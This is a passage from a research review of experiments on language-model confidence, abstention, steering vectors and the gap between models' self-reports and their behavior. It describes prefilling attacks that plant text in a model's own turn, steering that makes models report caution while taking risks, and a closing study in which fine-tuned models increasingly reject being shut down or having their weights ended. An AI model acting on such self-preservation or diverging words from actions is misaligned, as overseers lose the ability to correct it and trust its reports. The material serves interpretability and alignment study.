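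They tested this on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of them without steering, 66.5 percent with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0 percent with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2 percent when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 53.7 percent when steered most strongly towards high confidence. These figures imply that about 51 percent of the extra answers it gave in the second case were right, so steering towards low confidence had made Gemma withhold many correct answers.

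The swing in abstention is strong evidence that something in this direction affects the choice. Kumaran and colleagues did not report a comparison with random directions of the same size. A random direction would probably not produce such a large, graded swing, but the comparison would have shown how much any disturbance of that size changes abstention.

### Dividing the effect between two routes

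Steering could reduce abstention by raising Gemma's confidence, or by making Gemma more willing to answer at the same level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues call the second a change in policy. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through each of several intermediate variables (mediators).

The mediator for confidence was

M₁ = change in the probability of the best answer − change in the probability of abstaining.

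For policy, they fitted two curves relating abstention to the probability of the best answer, one without steering and one with it. The mediator M₂ for each trial was the difference between the curves at the probability observed on that trial.

The analysis first estimates how much each unit of steering changes a mediator. It then estimates how much that mediator changes the log-odds of abstaining when steering and the other mediator stay fixed. Multiplying the two estimates gives the effect of steering through that mediator. The total effect of steering was −0.82 per unit.

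| Route | Steering's effect on the mediator | Mediator's effect on abstention | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (M₁) | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67% |
| Policy (M₂) | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26% |
| Neither | | | −0.32 | 39% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because effects on log-odds are not exactly additive, as Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge. The shares therefore do not show that confidence and policy together leave only 7 percent unexplained.

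A mediation analysis also needs stronger assumptions than the steering experiment. The researchers chose the strength of the steering, so nothing else can explain its total effect, but they did not set the mediators. We can interpret the 67 percent causally only if we assume that steering changed nothing else that affects both M₁ and the choice, and that M₁ changed before the choice.

### Telling models when to abstain

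In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed the policy through the prompt. They told the models to estimate the chance that their answer was right, without writing the estimate down, and to answer only if it was above a threshold T. They varied T from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted when they would abstain. In GPT-4o, confidence and the threshold had about equally large effects. The threshold at which it abstained half the time was

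T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

When GPT-4o's confidence was 80 percent, its T₅₀, the threshold at which it abstained half the time, was 46 percent. Following the instruction exactly would have given a T₅₀ of 80, so GPT-4o was much too cautious. DeepSeek came close, at about 76. Gemma mostly ignored the original prompt, abstaining less than 5 percent of the time until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100. Gemma can evidently follow such a rule, but whether it does depends heavily on the wording.

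In this phase, Kumaran and colleagues also compared two measures relevant to the steering result, confidence from the first phase and the probability of the best answer under the threshold instruction. The probability correlated at −0.91 with abstention, and the threshold itself hardly mattered. They conclude that probabilities measured under the instruction already include the decision whether to abstain, so they relied on confidence measured before abstention was possible.

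### Confidence or an inclination to abstain?

The same reasoning casts doubt on the mediation analysis, because M₁ also comes from probabilities measured while Gemma could abstain. Gemma always output its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. M₁ is the change in the gap between the probability of the top answer and that of abstaining. Without steering, these probabilities averaged 0.37 and 0.25. For a question with these values, Gemma abstains whenever steering lowers the gap by more than 0.12, whatever the reason for the drop. A strong link between M₁ and abstention was therefore almost guaranteed.

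A rise in the probability of the best answer also doesn't show that Gemma became surer of it. The five probabilities add up to 1, so when abstaining becomes less likely, the four answers together become more likely. Suppose steering lowers the probability of abstaining from 0.25 to 0.10 and leaves the four answers in the same proportions. The best answer then rises from 0.37 to 0.37 × 0.90 / 0.75 = 0.44, but its share of the four answers' total probability stays at 49 percent. That share would be a better measure of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues calculated probabilities over the four answers alone in another part of the study, but not for the mediation analysis.

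The steering direction has a similar problem, since the researchers built it from the margin between answering and abstaining. Several precautions narrow down what it could represent. The researchers used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so the direction does not simply contrast right answers with wrong ones, or answering with abstaining. They also balanced the positions of the chosen options. When they added question difficulty to the mediation analysis, the share for confidence was 71.0 percent, and with a difficulty score based on Gemma's own answers it was 70.5 percent.

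None of these checks separates confidence from an inclination to abstain, and the two groups of questions differed in both. The best answer had an average probability of 0.64 in the high-margin group and 0.29 in the low-margin group, while abstaining had 0.12 and 0.27. Among the four real answers alone, the best answer had about 73 percent of the probability in the high-margin group and 40 percent in the low-margin group, so the vector probably reflects a good deal of confidence and some inclination to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues derived the vector from the phase that allowed abstaining because they wanted the form of confidence that Gemma uses when it can abstain. A vector from the first phase, where abstaining was impossible, would have allowed a cleaner test.

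Another of their results suggests that confidence does not fully explain when Gemma abstains. They trained classifiers on Gemma's activations from just before it answered in the first phase, when it had not yet seen an option to abstain. After they removed what both measures of confidence could explain, the activations still predicted whether Gemma would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.77. The difficulty and meaning of the question accounted for very little of this. Kumaran and colleagues leave open what the additional signal is.

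### What does stated confidence track?

The models' verbal confidence also helped predict abstention. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC), and how much each improved the prediction of abstention in the second phase when added to the other. The improvement is on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average rate and 1 means perfect prediction.

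| Model | AUROC, verbal | AUROC, log-probability | Gain from adding verbal | Gain from adding log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

Verbal confidence was barely better than chance at identifying right answers, but in three of the four models it improved predictions of abstention about as much as log-probability confidence did, or more. This suggests that a model's stated confidence may reflect its tendency to commit to an answer more than the likelihood that the answer is right.

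Kumaran (2026) tested this idea in June in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. He modeled the design on the experiments in which rats wait for a reward after choosing, but measured the report separately from the choice. A model first answered a question, then rated its confidence in a separate call. In another call, it saw the question and its answer again, but not its confidence rating, and decided whether to show the answer to a user or abstain.

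For each kind of confidence, he calculated

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

Four models each answered two sets of questions without written reasoning. The gap for verbal confidence on the labeled scale was positive in all eight cases, from 0.05 to 0.26. For log-probability confidence, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.14, with a median of about 0.02. In four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, the gap for verbal confidence was positive in 15 of 16 cases. The reasoning models received their written reasoning again both when they rated their confidence and when they decided whether to abstain, so any doubts in that text could have influenced both responses.

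A positive gap alone does not show that verbal confidence reflects anything besides correctness. Suppose a model gives 90 percent confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 right, then gives 60 percent confidence on another 50 and gets 30 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. If it abstains whenever its confidence is 60 percent, confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1. But the AUROC for correctness is 0.70, because 30 right answers have low confidence and 5 wrong ones have high confidence. The gap is 0.30 even though the model's stated confidence reflects only its chance of being right.

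Kumaran therefore compares two accounts of verbal confidence. In the first, it is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when this estimate falls below a threshold. In the second, it also contains a component, unrelated to correctness, that reflects whether the model is ready to commit to its answer.

To choose between them, he removed the part of verbal confidence that log-probability confidence could predict and tested what was left. In the eight cases without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). When he did the reverse, what remained of log-probability confidence predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). He concludes that verbal confidence contains a component tied to commitment.

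This conclusion depends on whether the noise also affects the model's choices. Kumaran expected the remainder to predict neither outcome if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. But if the model abstains when that noisy estimate is low, noise that lowers the estimate also makes abstention more likely. For example, a model that overestimates its knowledge of Brazilian football would state too much confidence on those questions and answer too many of them. The part of its confidence that comes from this mistake would predict its choices but not its accuracy, as Kumaran found. The misleading surface cues in Ackerman's Delegate Game could have the same effect.

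The residual analysis therefore can't distinguish a readiness to commit from a mistaken belief about being right. It does show that the report and the choice share a cause beyond log-probability confidence.

### A shared state without control by the report

Kumaran looked for this common cause in the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. A classifier trained on these activations predicted whether Gemma would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but another classifier predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two classifiers used almost perpendicular directions. Activations from the end of the question, before the answer options, predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68. Much of the information about the decision therefore arose after Gemma had read the question.

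He then built one steering vector from answers with high and low verbal confidence, w(verbal), and another from answers with high and low log-probability confidence, w(log-prob). The two partly overlapped, so he removed the overlap:

w(verbal only) = w(verbal) − [w(verbal) · u] × u,

where u is w(log-prob) scaled to length 1 and the dot measures how far one vector extends along the other. He added or subtracted the result at the last token of the prompt that asked for the decision. Steering towards low confidence raised abstention on 200 new questions. Steering towards high confidence lowered it less, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained in the first place. The part specific to log-probability confidence also affected abstention.

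This avoids one weakness of the earlier steering experiment, because Kumaran sorted the answers by stated confidence, before Gemma 4 had the option to abstain. But answers with low stated confidence were also the ones Gemma 4 would later tend to withhold, so the vector could still encode a tendency to abstain. The result also comes from one model and one set of questions. In Gemma 3, the two confidence vectors were so similar that he did not try to separate them.

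Kumaran claims that the confidence report and the later decision reflect a shared internal state, and that a direction taken from this state can change the decision. He says explicitly that he does not claim the report causes the decision. The experiment could not have shown such an effect, because the report was never in the context when the model decided.

If one internal state produces both the report and the choice, changing that state should change both. But neither study reports how steering changed the models' stated confidence.

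### Steering risk-taking

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured both words and choices under the same steering. It tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. The models made choices in two games from psychology. In one, a player turns over cards for points but risks hitting a losing card. In the other, a player pumps up a balloon that earns more as it grows but may burst. The models also described themselves in a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take specific risks. They played the games and answered the questionnaires in separate contexts, so no answer could influence a later choice.

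The researchers built steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families:

- Task instructions contrasted commands to take or avoid risk in a game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible".
- Own choices contrasted game situations in which the model itself tended to take more or less risk.
- Risk descriptions contrasted people who do and do not take risks, without mentioning the games.
- Personality profiles contrasted broad traits associated with risk-taking, such as being outgoing, without mentioning risk.

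They measured the difference between the model's responses with each vector added and with it subtracted. They divided this difference by the standard deviation of the differences that random vectors produced, and counted an effect only if the result exceeded 3.5 in the intended direction. The table shows the median effects.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behavior | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
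| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk questionnaire), 6.9 (personality) |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The risk descriptions and personality profiles changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behavior in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Stronger steering did not change behavior either. A model could therefore describe itself as a risk-taker without taking more risks.

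By contrast, vectors from the model's own choices changed behavior in all 16 combinations but had weak and inconsistent effects on self-reports. They kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other game, so they may have represented something specific to one game, such as how favorable the cards looked, rather than a general appetite for risk.

Task instructions seemed to change both, but much of their effect on behavior came from cues about quantity. For example, "Flip as many cards as possible" is an instruction to choose a large number as well as to take a risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve cues about quantities, task wording and answer formats from the vectors, only 32 percent of the behavioral effect remained, compared with 74 percent for vectors from the model's own choices.

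The vectors that changed behavior were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-reports. When the researchers removed from each behavioral vector the part it shared with the self-report vectors, it kept 92 to 97 percent of its effect. But perpendicular vectors can still influence a model through the same later computation. When the researchers removed directions from the model's activations throughout the computation, rather than only from the added vector, much more of the effect was lost. Some of this loss may reflect damage to the model's general ability to give numerical answers.

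### Setting words against choices

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined one vector of each kind:

v = (1 − β) × B + s × β × S.

The vector B changes behavior, the vector S changes self-reports, and both are scaled to length 1. The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the researchers rescaled the combined vector before adding it. The combined vector should push the model's words and choices in the same direction when s = +1 and in opposite directions when s = −1.

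When the two parts were aligned, words and choices moved together in 91 percent of cases. When the researchers flipped the sign of the self-report part, words and choices moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. For example, a model could report more caution while taking more risk. These figures measure the direction of each change but not its size. Giving the self-report part more weight made words and choices move in opposite directions more often, but it also weakened the effect on behavior.

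Ministral was harder to steer when its words and choices were pushed in opposite directions. It reached the intended state 29 percentage points less often with flipped vectors than with aligned ones, while Qwen reached it equally often with both. Opposite steering was harder when the behavioral vector also moved self-reports slightly in the same direction as choices. Words and choices are therefore not completely independent in these models, but the link is weak enough that steering can override it.

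An aligned vector changes both a model's words and its choices, but it consists of two parts that work largely separately. So if steering a model along one direction makes it both express doubt and abstain, this does not show that a single state of doubt causes both.

### Why confidence and risk-taking may differ

The results on risk-taking seem to contradict Kumaran's shared state, which may be because the studies built their vectors from different sources. Kocielnik and colleagues took most of their self-report vectors from descriptions of other people, while Kumaran took his from the ratings a model had given its own answers. A description of a thrill-seeker may change how a model talks about itself without affecting anything it uses to make choices in a card game.

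In Kumaran's study, a model's report and choice were also about the same thing. The model rated an answer and then decided whether to stand by it. In the risk-taking study, a model might report whether it would invest in a speculative stock and then decide how many cards to turn over. People's willingness to take risks also varies between areas of life, so a weaker link between report and choice is to be expected there. In the comparisons of words with choices, models also predicted their own conduct better when asked specific questions than when asked general ones, which fits this explanation.

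The vector that Kumaran and colleagues used on Gemma 3 most resembles the own-choice vectors, because they built it from how strongly Gemma leaned towards answering and tested it on the same kind of multiple-choice question. In the risk-taking study, own-choice vectors had by far the largest effects on behavior, but those effects mostly disappeared in another game. The swing from 66.5 to 7.0 percent may therefore also be specific to the task. If the vector represents confidence, it should also affect other choices that depend on confidence, such as asking for a hint, checking an answer or betting on it. If it represents a preference for answering over abstaining, it should have little effect on a bet placed after the answer.

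The models also differed in size. Those in the risk-taking study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the steered Gemma models had 27 or 31 billion. Self-reports might be more closely linked to behavior in larger models, but no experiment described here steers both confidence and risk-taking in the same model.

### Causal bypassing

An intervention can change a report by a route that does not pass through the state the report describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, named this problem. A researcher who changes a state and sees the report change accordingly would like to conclude

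intervention → state → report.

But the same result could come from

state ← intervention → report.

In the second diagram, the intervention is the common cause. The report is accurate, but it would stay the same if something else later changed the state.

Morris and Plunkett give three examples. Fine-tuning a model to take risks may also teach it the fact "I am risk-seeking", which it would keep reporting even if it stopped taking risks. A hint in a prompt may influence a model's answer and separately lead the model to mention the hint. Injecting the concept of bread may make a model say it is thinking about bread only because the injection makes it talk about bread.

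To avoid the problem, they recommended changing the state in a way that could not plausibly produce an accurate report by any other route. They thought only one experiment had done this, Lindsey's test of whether Claude could detect an injected concept. A vector for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of injection, so it should not directly cause a model to report an injection. They did not apply this argument to the model's ability to name the concept, because the vector could directly produce the name.

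In the comments, the philosopher Derek Shiller objects that even the "yes" could be a bypass. He imagines a playwright who has bet that he can work the word "aardvark" into a play about brain stimulation. When the surgeon asks his patient whether she feels anything, the playwright has her say "yes" so that she can then report seeing an aardvark. Her "yes" isn't evidence of what anyone experienced. Similarly, an injected concept may incline a model to write about that concept, and claiming to detect a thought is a natural way to bring it up.

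Lindsey responded with a quick follow-up in which the prompt told a model that detected nothing to describe a concept of its own choice. The model could then write about the injected concept whether it said "yes" or "no". The results were similar. Shiller considers this decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation but wants more experiments.

Another test is to inject one concept and ask about a different one. *Introspection or entropy?* found that "yes" answers from open models were equally common whether or not the two concepts matched. This is evidence against the models accurately identifying the injected concept, but a model that detects injections without identifying them would produce the same result.

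Steering can bypass the internal state when it changes choices, as well as when it changes reports. When steering makes a model abstain, it may act through the model's confidence or push directly towards the option to abstain. The Gemma 3 experiment leaves open which of these happened. A direction that changes both the report and the choice could bypass the state for either one, as the combined risk-taking vectors do by design.

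When a steered model writes "unsure" and then abstains more, the steering may have caused the abstentions directly, or the word may have contributed. A researcher could test whether the word matters by keeping the steering the same and replacing "unsure" with "sure" in a random half of the trials.

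## Changing the self-report itself

An experimenter can edit a model's self-report, for example by replacing "unsure" with "sure" in its side of the conversation, and watch what it chooses next. This requires no access to the model's activations. Researchers have edited models' stated preferences, earlier answers and written reasoning in this way. They have also trained models on hundreds of statements about themselves and looked for changes in behavior. None of the experiments described here inserted a statement of confidence before a decision to abstain, so the evidence comes from related cases.

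### Questionnaire and task in one conversation

The simplest way to place a report before a choice is to ask for the report first in the same conversation. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) avoided this by starting a new chat for every prompt, so that a preference the model had already stated could not influence its later decisions. Kocielnik and colleagues tested for this influence by giving models the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation or in two. Neither the questionnaire nor the task told the models to be consistent.

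They also compared each model's reports under one arrangement with its reports under the other, and did the same for its behavior, to find out why separating the two parts broke the link between reports and behavior for sycophancy but not for honesty. All the figures in the table are correlations.

| Behavior | Report and behavior, one conversation | Report and behavior, separate | Reports across arrangements | Behavior across arrangements |
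|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The models described their sycophancy fairly similarly in both arrangements, but how sycophantic they were in one was unrelated to how sycophantic they were in the other. In one Qwen model, the correlation between behavior in the two arrangements was −0.96, so the settings that made it most sycophantic after the questionnaire made it least sycophantic without it. The earlier questions and answers therefore changed what the models did. To separate the effect of the answers from that of the questions, an experimenter would have to keep the questions and delete or reverse the answers.

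Seeing its own report also doesn't always make a model behave more consistently with it. In both arrangements, models that reported a stronger intention to categorize people without bias gave more stereotyped answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to behave contrary to its reports even when they were in the same conversation, with an overall correlation of −0.53.

### Planting a preference

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, came closer to setting a report directly. They wanted to know whether models notice when someone has written part of their side of a conversation, a technique known as prefilling. GPT-5 wrote harmless questions such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbuster games. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions on which it gave the same preference in all seven of their paraphrases. They then planted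 text that favored the other option in one of three places:

- an earlier reply, after which the user asked for "one final answer";
- the first 25 words or so of the model's answer, cut off in mid-sentence;
- the model's written reasoning, also cut off in mid-sentence.

When the planted text was in its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the planted preference 48.6 percent of the time, so it kept to that preference in about half the cases, even though it had chosen the other option in all seven paraphrases. The reported figures imply that it followed a planted earlier reply about two thirds of the time and a planted start to its answer at least 80 percent of the time. The last figure is the least informative, because a model whose answer has already begun to argue for blockbuster games has to contradict that argument to recommend anything else.

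The models' own preferences still affected their choices. Across the models, the odds of abandoning planted text ranged from 6.5 to 32 times as high when the text opposed the model's usual preference as when it supported it. This resembles the case where an internal state and a report both affect the choice.

However, the planted text gave reasons as well as a preference, and the same paragraph from a user might have persuaded Opus 4.5 just as much. After a planted earlier reply, the model only had to answer the same question again. The experiment therefore shows that a stated preference can affect how the model restates it, but not that it affects a different decision.

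Models can also recognize planted text. When Wang and colleagues asked in a follow-up question whether any earlier text had come from someone else, Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35 percent of the opposing texts, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own. With more explicit prompting, it flagged 95 percent of the planted reasoning. Even so, for 28 percent of the planted answer openings, Opus 4.5 followed the planted preference and then said that the text was not its own. Rewriting planted reasoning in another model's style made the Claude models flag it more often but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it.

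A false report has less effect when the true one is still visible. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) borrowed a method from research on choice blindness, in which an experimenter tells people that they chose an option they had rejected. In a pilot with 100 pairs of replies, DeepSeek-V3 picked the better reply and the experimenter congratulated it on picking the other. The model could look back at its answer, and it caught 99 of the 100 errors. In an example where its first preference had been weak, it accepted the error and gave reasons that contradicted its earlier ones. An experimenter testing a false report therefore has to replace the original, not just contradict it.

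### Hiding an answer or giving it another author

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, manipulated models' earlier answers instead of their preferences. Their main experiment asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". This prompt also included either no advice or advice from a fictional second model, along with that model's accuracy. Gemma could then change its answer.

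Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 85.0 and 39.2 percent. Gemma never changed its answer when there was no advice and the first answer was visible. Seeing its first answer also raised the probability Gemma gave to that option by about 0.21.

A visible answer might have this effect only because it gives Gemma information about which option is right. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues attributed the same answer to another model. Gemma then changed its answer 33.2 percent of the time when it could see the attributed answer and 31.3 percent when it couldn't, so a visible answer had almost no effect unless it was presented as Gemma's own.

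Kumaran and colleagues also planted wrong answers in an easier task, where the model had to pick which of two numbers was even. The model changed 74.5 percent of the planted wrong answers but only 8.8 percent of its own correct ones. So it did not simply copy whatever answer appeared under its name, though it kept about a quarter of the planted wrong answers.

"My answer is b" reports the model's choice rather than its confidence. But this is the clearest evidence that a model's words can affect its next choice because they are its own. One weakness is that the prompt included a statement that someone had replaced Gemma's answer with "xx", which may have led it to reconsider. Deleting the answer without a trace would avoid this. Gemma also picked its answers partly at random, so some of the changes after a hidden answer were just new picks rather than changes of mind.

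### Edited reasoning as a precedent

Researchers have been making such edits to written reasoning for longer. When Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's reasoning steps with random ones, its accuracy fell sharply on multiplication but hardly changed on addition. In the philosophy paper *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Šekrst (2026) summarizes recent work as suggesting that written reasoning is largely "post hoc" and "causally bypassed", meaning that a model often reaches its answer some other way and writes the reasoning to justify it.

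The planted reasoning in Wang and colleagues' experiment nevertheless changed about half of Opus 4.5's stated preferences. These results are compatible if written text has less influence when the rest of the computation firmly fixes the answer. GPT-4 could add without written steps, and a model can identify which of two numbers is even regardless of what it has supposedly answered. A choice between two kinds of video game is less firmly fixed, so a few sentences can change it. If stated confidence works the same way, its effect should be largest when the model is close to undecided about abstaining.

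Wang and colleagues could not edit the hidden reasoning of closed models such as Opus 4.5, so they wrote a visible passage marked as thinking instead. This passage may have affected the models differently than an edit to their hidden reasoning would have.

### Controls for a planted report

A planted "unsure" could make a model abstain for reasons unrelated to self-report. Any mention of doubt might make it cautious, or any extra sentence might disrupt its behavior. Controls could separate these possibilities, as the earlier invented example shows. In that example, 40 of 100 questions were doubtful. Doubt made abstention more likely, and the model's own "unsure" raised the probability of abstention by 0.30. Suppose that "unsure" from another speaker raises it by only 0.10.

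| Text before the choice | Expected abstentions |
|---|---|
| "I am unsure", planted as the model's words | 56 |
| "I am sure", planted as the model's words | 26 |
| "I am unsure", attributed to another model | 36 |
| An irrelevant sentence of the same length | 26 |
| The model's own report, left in place | 38 |
| The model's own report, deleted before the choice | 26 |

Planting "unsure" instead of "sure" adds 30 abstentions. The other speaker's doubt adds 10 compared with the irrelevant sentence, so 10 of the 30 would come from the mention of doubt and 20 from the model having expressed it. "Sure" gives the same result as the irrelevant sentence, so in this example the full increase comes from planting "unsure".

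Deletion instead measures the effect of the reports that the model makes on its own. The model outputs "unsure" on only the 40 doubtful questions, so deleting its reports prevents 40 × 0.30 = 12 abstentions. Developers would care about this figure most, since nobody plants reports in ordinary use.

A planted self-report may also be one the model might never have produced. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a similar problem with explanations. Its experiment held an answer fixed and asked models to explain it, so on some questions they had to justify an answer they had not chosen, which the paper warns is not the same as explaining a real choice. Planting "I am unsure" raises the same difficulty on questions where the model would have said it was sure. Researchers can record the model's natural report in another run and analyze cases where the planted report matches it separately from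 cases where it doesn't, as Wang and colleagues did with supporting and opposing preferences.

### Letting chance write the report

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so researchers can vary a report without planting anything. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten. The text before that question was the same in every run, so each model's internal state was also the same, and it could not have held a different secret choice in each run.

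Shkolnikov then let the model pick an option at random and put that option into the conversation. The model later preferred that option in about 99 percent of cases. Its explanations also matched it, so a model could give a reason for a random choice.

The later question asked about the same choice, so the model could answer by reading that choice in the text. But the same logic applies to reports of confidence. Suppose a model sometimes writes "sure" and sometimes "unsure" after exactly the same text. Its internal state before that word is identical in every run, so that state cannot explain why its later choices differ. Chance assigns the report, as a coin flip assigns treatment in a drug trial, but the model still writes the report itself.

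This only works on questions where the model could plausibly write either word. Any reasoning before the report also has to be the same in every run, so that the runs differ only in the report.

### Training on first-person reactions

The other approach is to change how a model habitually talks about itself. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its predictions on Beck's cognitive model, which underlies cognitive behavioral therapy. According to Beck, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and how they cope. If language models work similarly, training one on the immediate thoughts alone should also change the core belief and its other effects.

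Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write short first-person reactions to 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus. The reactions reflected each of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable. The researchers then took ten models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a separate version of each model for each belief, using about 343 reactions per version. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the reactions.

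To measure the result, they used a questionnaire that clinicians had written. It described 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The models did not write anything. For each reply r, the researchers calculated

score(r) = (1 / number of tokens in r) × Σ log p(token | the text before it),

and counted the reply with the highest score as the model's choice. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long replies from losing merely because they are long.

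The analysis covered five kinds of question that were not used in training: statements about the self, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. Before training, a model chose each of the six beliefs 16.7 percent of the time on average. After training, it chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, depending on the model. The increase was 19 to 32 points for statements about the self and 8 to 22 points for coping. Even the coping questions only had the model choose the sentence that best described its conduct, so all these results concern what a model would say.

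Wu and colleagues checked several simpler explanations:

- **Fine-tuning in general.** They trained three of the models on emotionally neutral reactions to the same situations. The versions trained on a belief chose that belief more often than the neutral versions did in all 18 comparisons for each model.
- **A gloomier or more cheerful tone.** Tone alone would have spread the choices evenly over the three beliefs with the same tone, at 33 percent each. The trained belief instead received 46 to 52 percent. Only training on "unlovable" raised another belief, "worthless", more than its own.
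- **Copied wording.** Removing the questions and replies that most resembled the training text changed the results by at most 2.2 points.

They also presented the same sentences in four ways. The table shows how many points the choice of the trained belief rose.

| Presentation in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
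| The thoughts of someone called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own written thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Training a model to produce the sentences as its own replies had the largest effect, but most of the effect remained when the sentences were attributed to Sam. The first-person thought record had less effect than Sam's thoughts, so the word "I" did not explain the effect. Models also changed their judgments about Jordan, who never appeared in training, about as much as their judgments about themselves. They seem to have learned a general outlook on people at least as much as a belief about themselves.

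Another result weakens the case for a belief. Some of the increase could come from the model becoming more likely to produce certain kinds of sentences in any situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something", the increase in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief.

### Saying "I don't know" to answerable questions

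The abstention results are harder to dismiss as a habit of wording. Wu and colleagues added the option "I don't know" to factual multiple-choice questions and measured its probability. In all five sets of trained models, the version trained on being incapable gave "I don't know" a probability 7 to 16 percentage points higher than the version trained on being capable did.

The incapable versions had not lost their knowledge, since the two versions answered almost the same number of questions correctly without the "I don't know" option. When that option was available, the incapable version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose it on questions that both had answered correctly. The phrase "I don't know" occurred in only 4 of the incapable version's 343 training reactions, and in 5 of the reactions for being worthless, which had a smaller effect on abstention.

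These ratios compare two versions with opposite training, so they don't show how far either one moved from the original model. They also don't show that the incapable version became better at judging when to abstain. Training a model to voice self-doubt may make it abstain more often, but much of that could be on questions it would have answered correctly.

Wu and colleagues predicted the abstention result before testing. They tested 17 behavioral measures, and only one other prediction held in every set. Models trained on the belief that they are worthless were less likely to state a need of their own than models trained on the belief that they are worthy. Models trained on the two versions of the belief about being loved showed no clear difference in behavior.

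Stated confidence changed with the tone of the belief, whatever the belief was about, while abstention changed mainly with the belief about competence. If lower stated confidence had caused the increase in abstention, training models to believe they were worthless should have increased abstention about as much as training them to believe they were incapable, but it had a smaller effect in every set. The training therefore seems to have affected stated confidence and abstention in partly separate ways.

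### Training a model on what "I" refers to

The reactions in Wu and colleagues' data were emotional, so training on them may have taught an attitude directly. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tried to avoid this by training only on definitions. They fine-tuned five versions of each of five models, giving each version a different definition of "I": the model's weights, the running process, the family of related models, the model's goal or its preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 questions and answers about what it was, what would count as the same individual and when it would end. The answers contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments.

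Hao and Ho then told the model that a maintainer planned to permanently end one of these five things and asked whether it approved. In another scenario, the model ranked what to carry over into a new deployment. They also asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the model itself. The table shows averages over the five models and changes from the original models in percentage points.

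| What "I" refers to | Rejects ending it | Ranks it first to keep | Says an identical copy is itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | +74 | 70% |
| Running process | +52 | +45 | 0% |
| Model family | +27 | +55 | 39% |
| Goal | +8 | +46 | 80% |
| Preferences | +24 | +4 | 83% |

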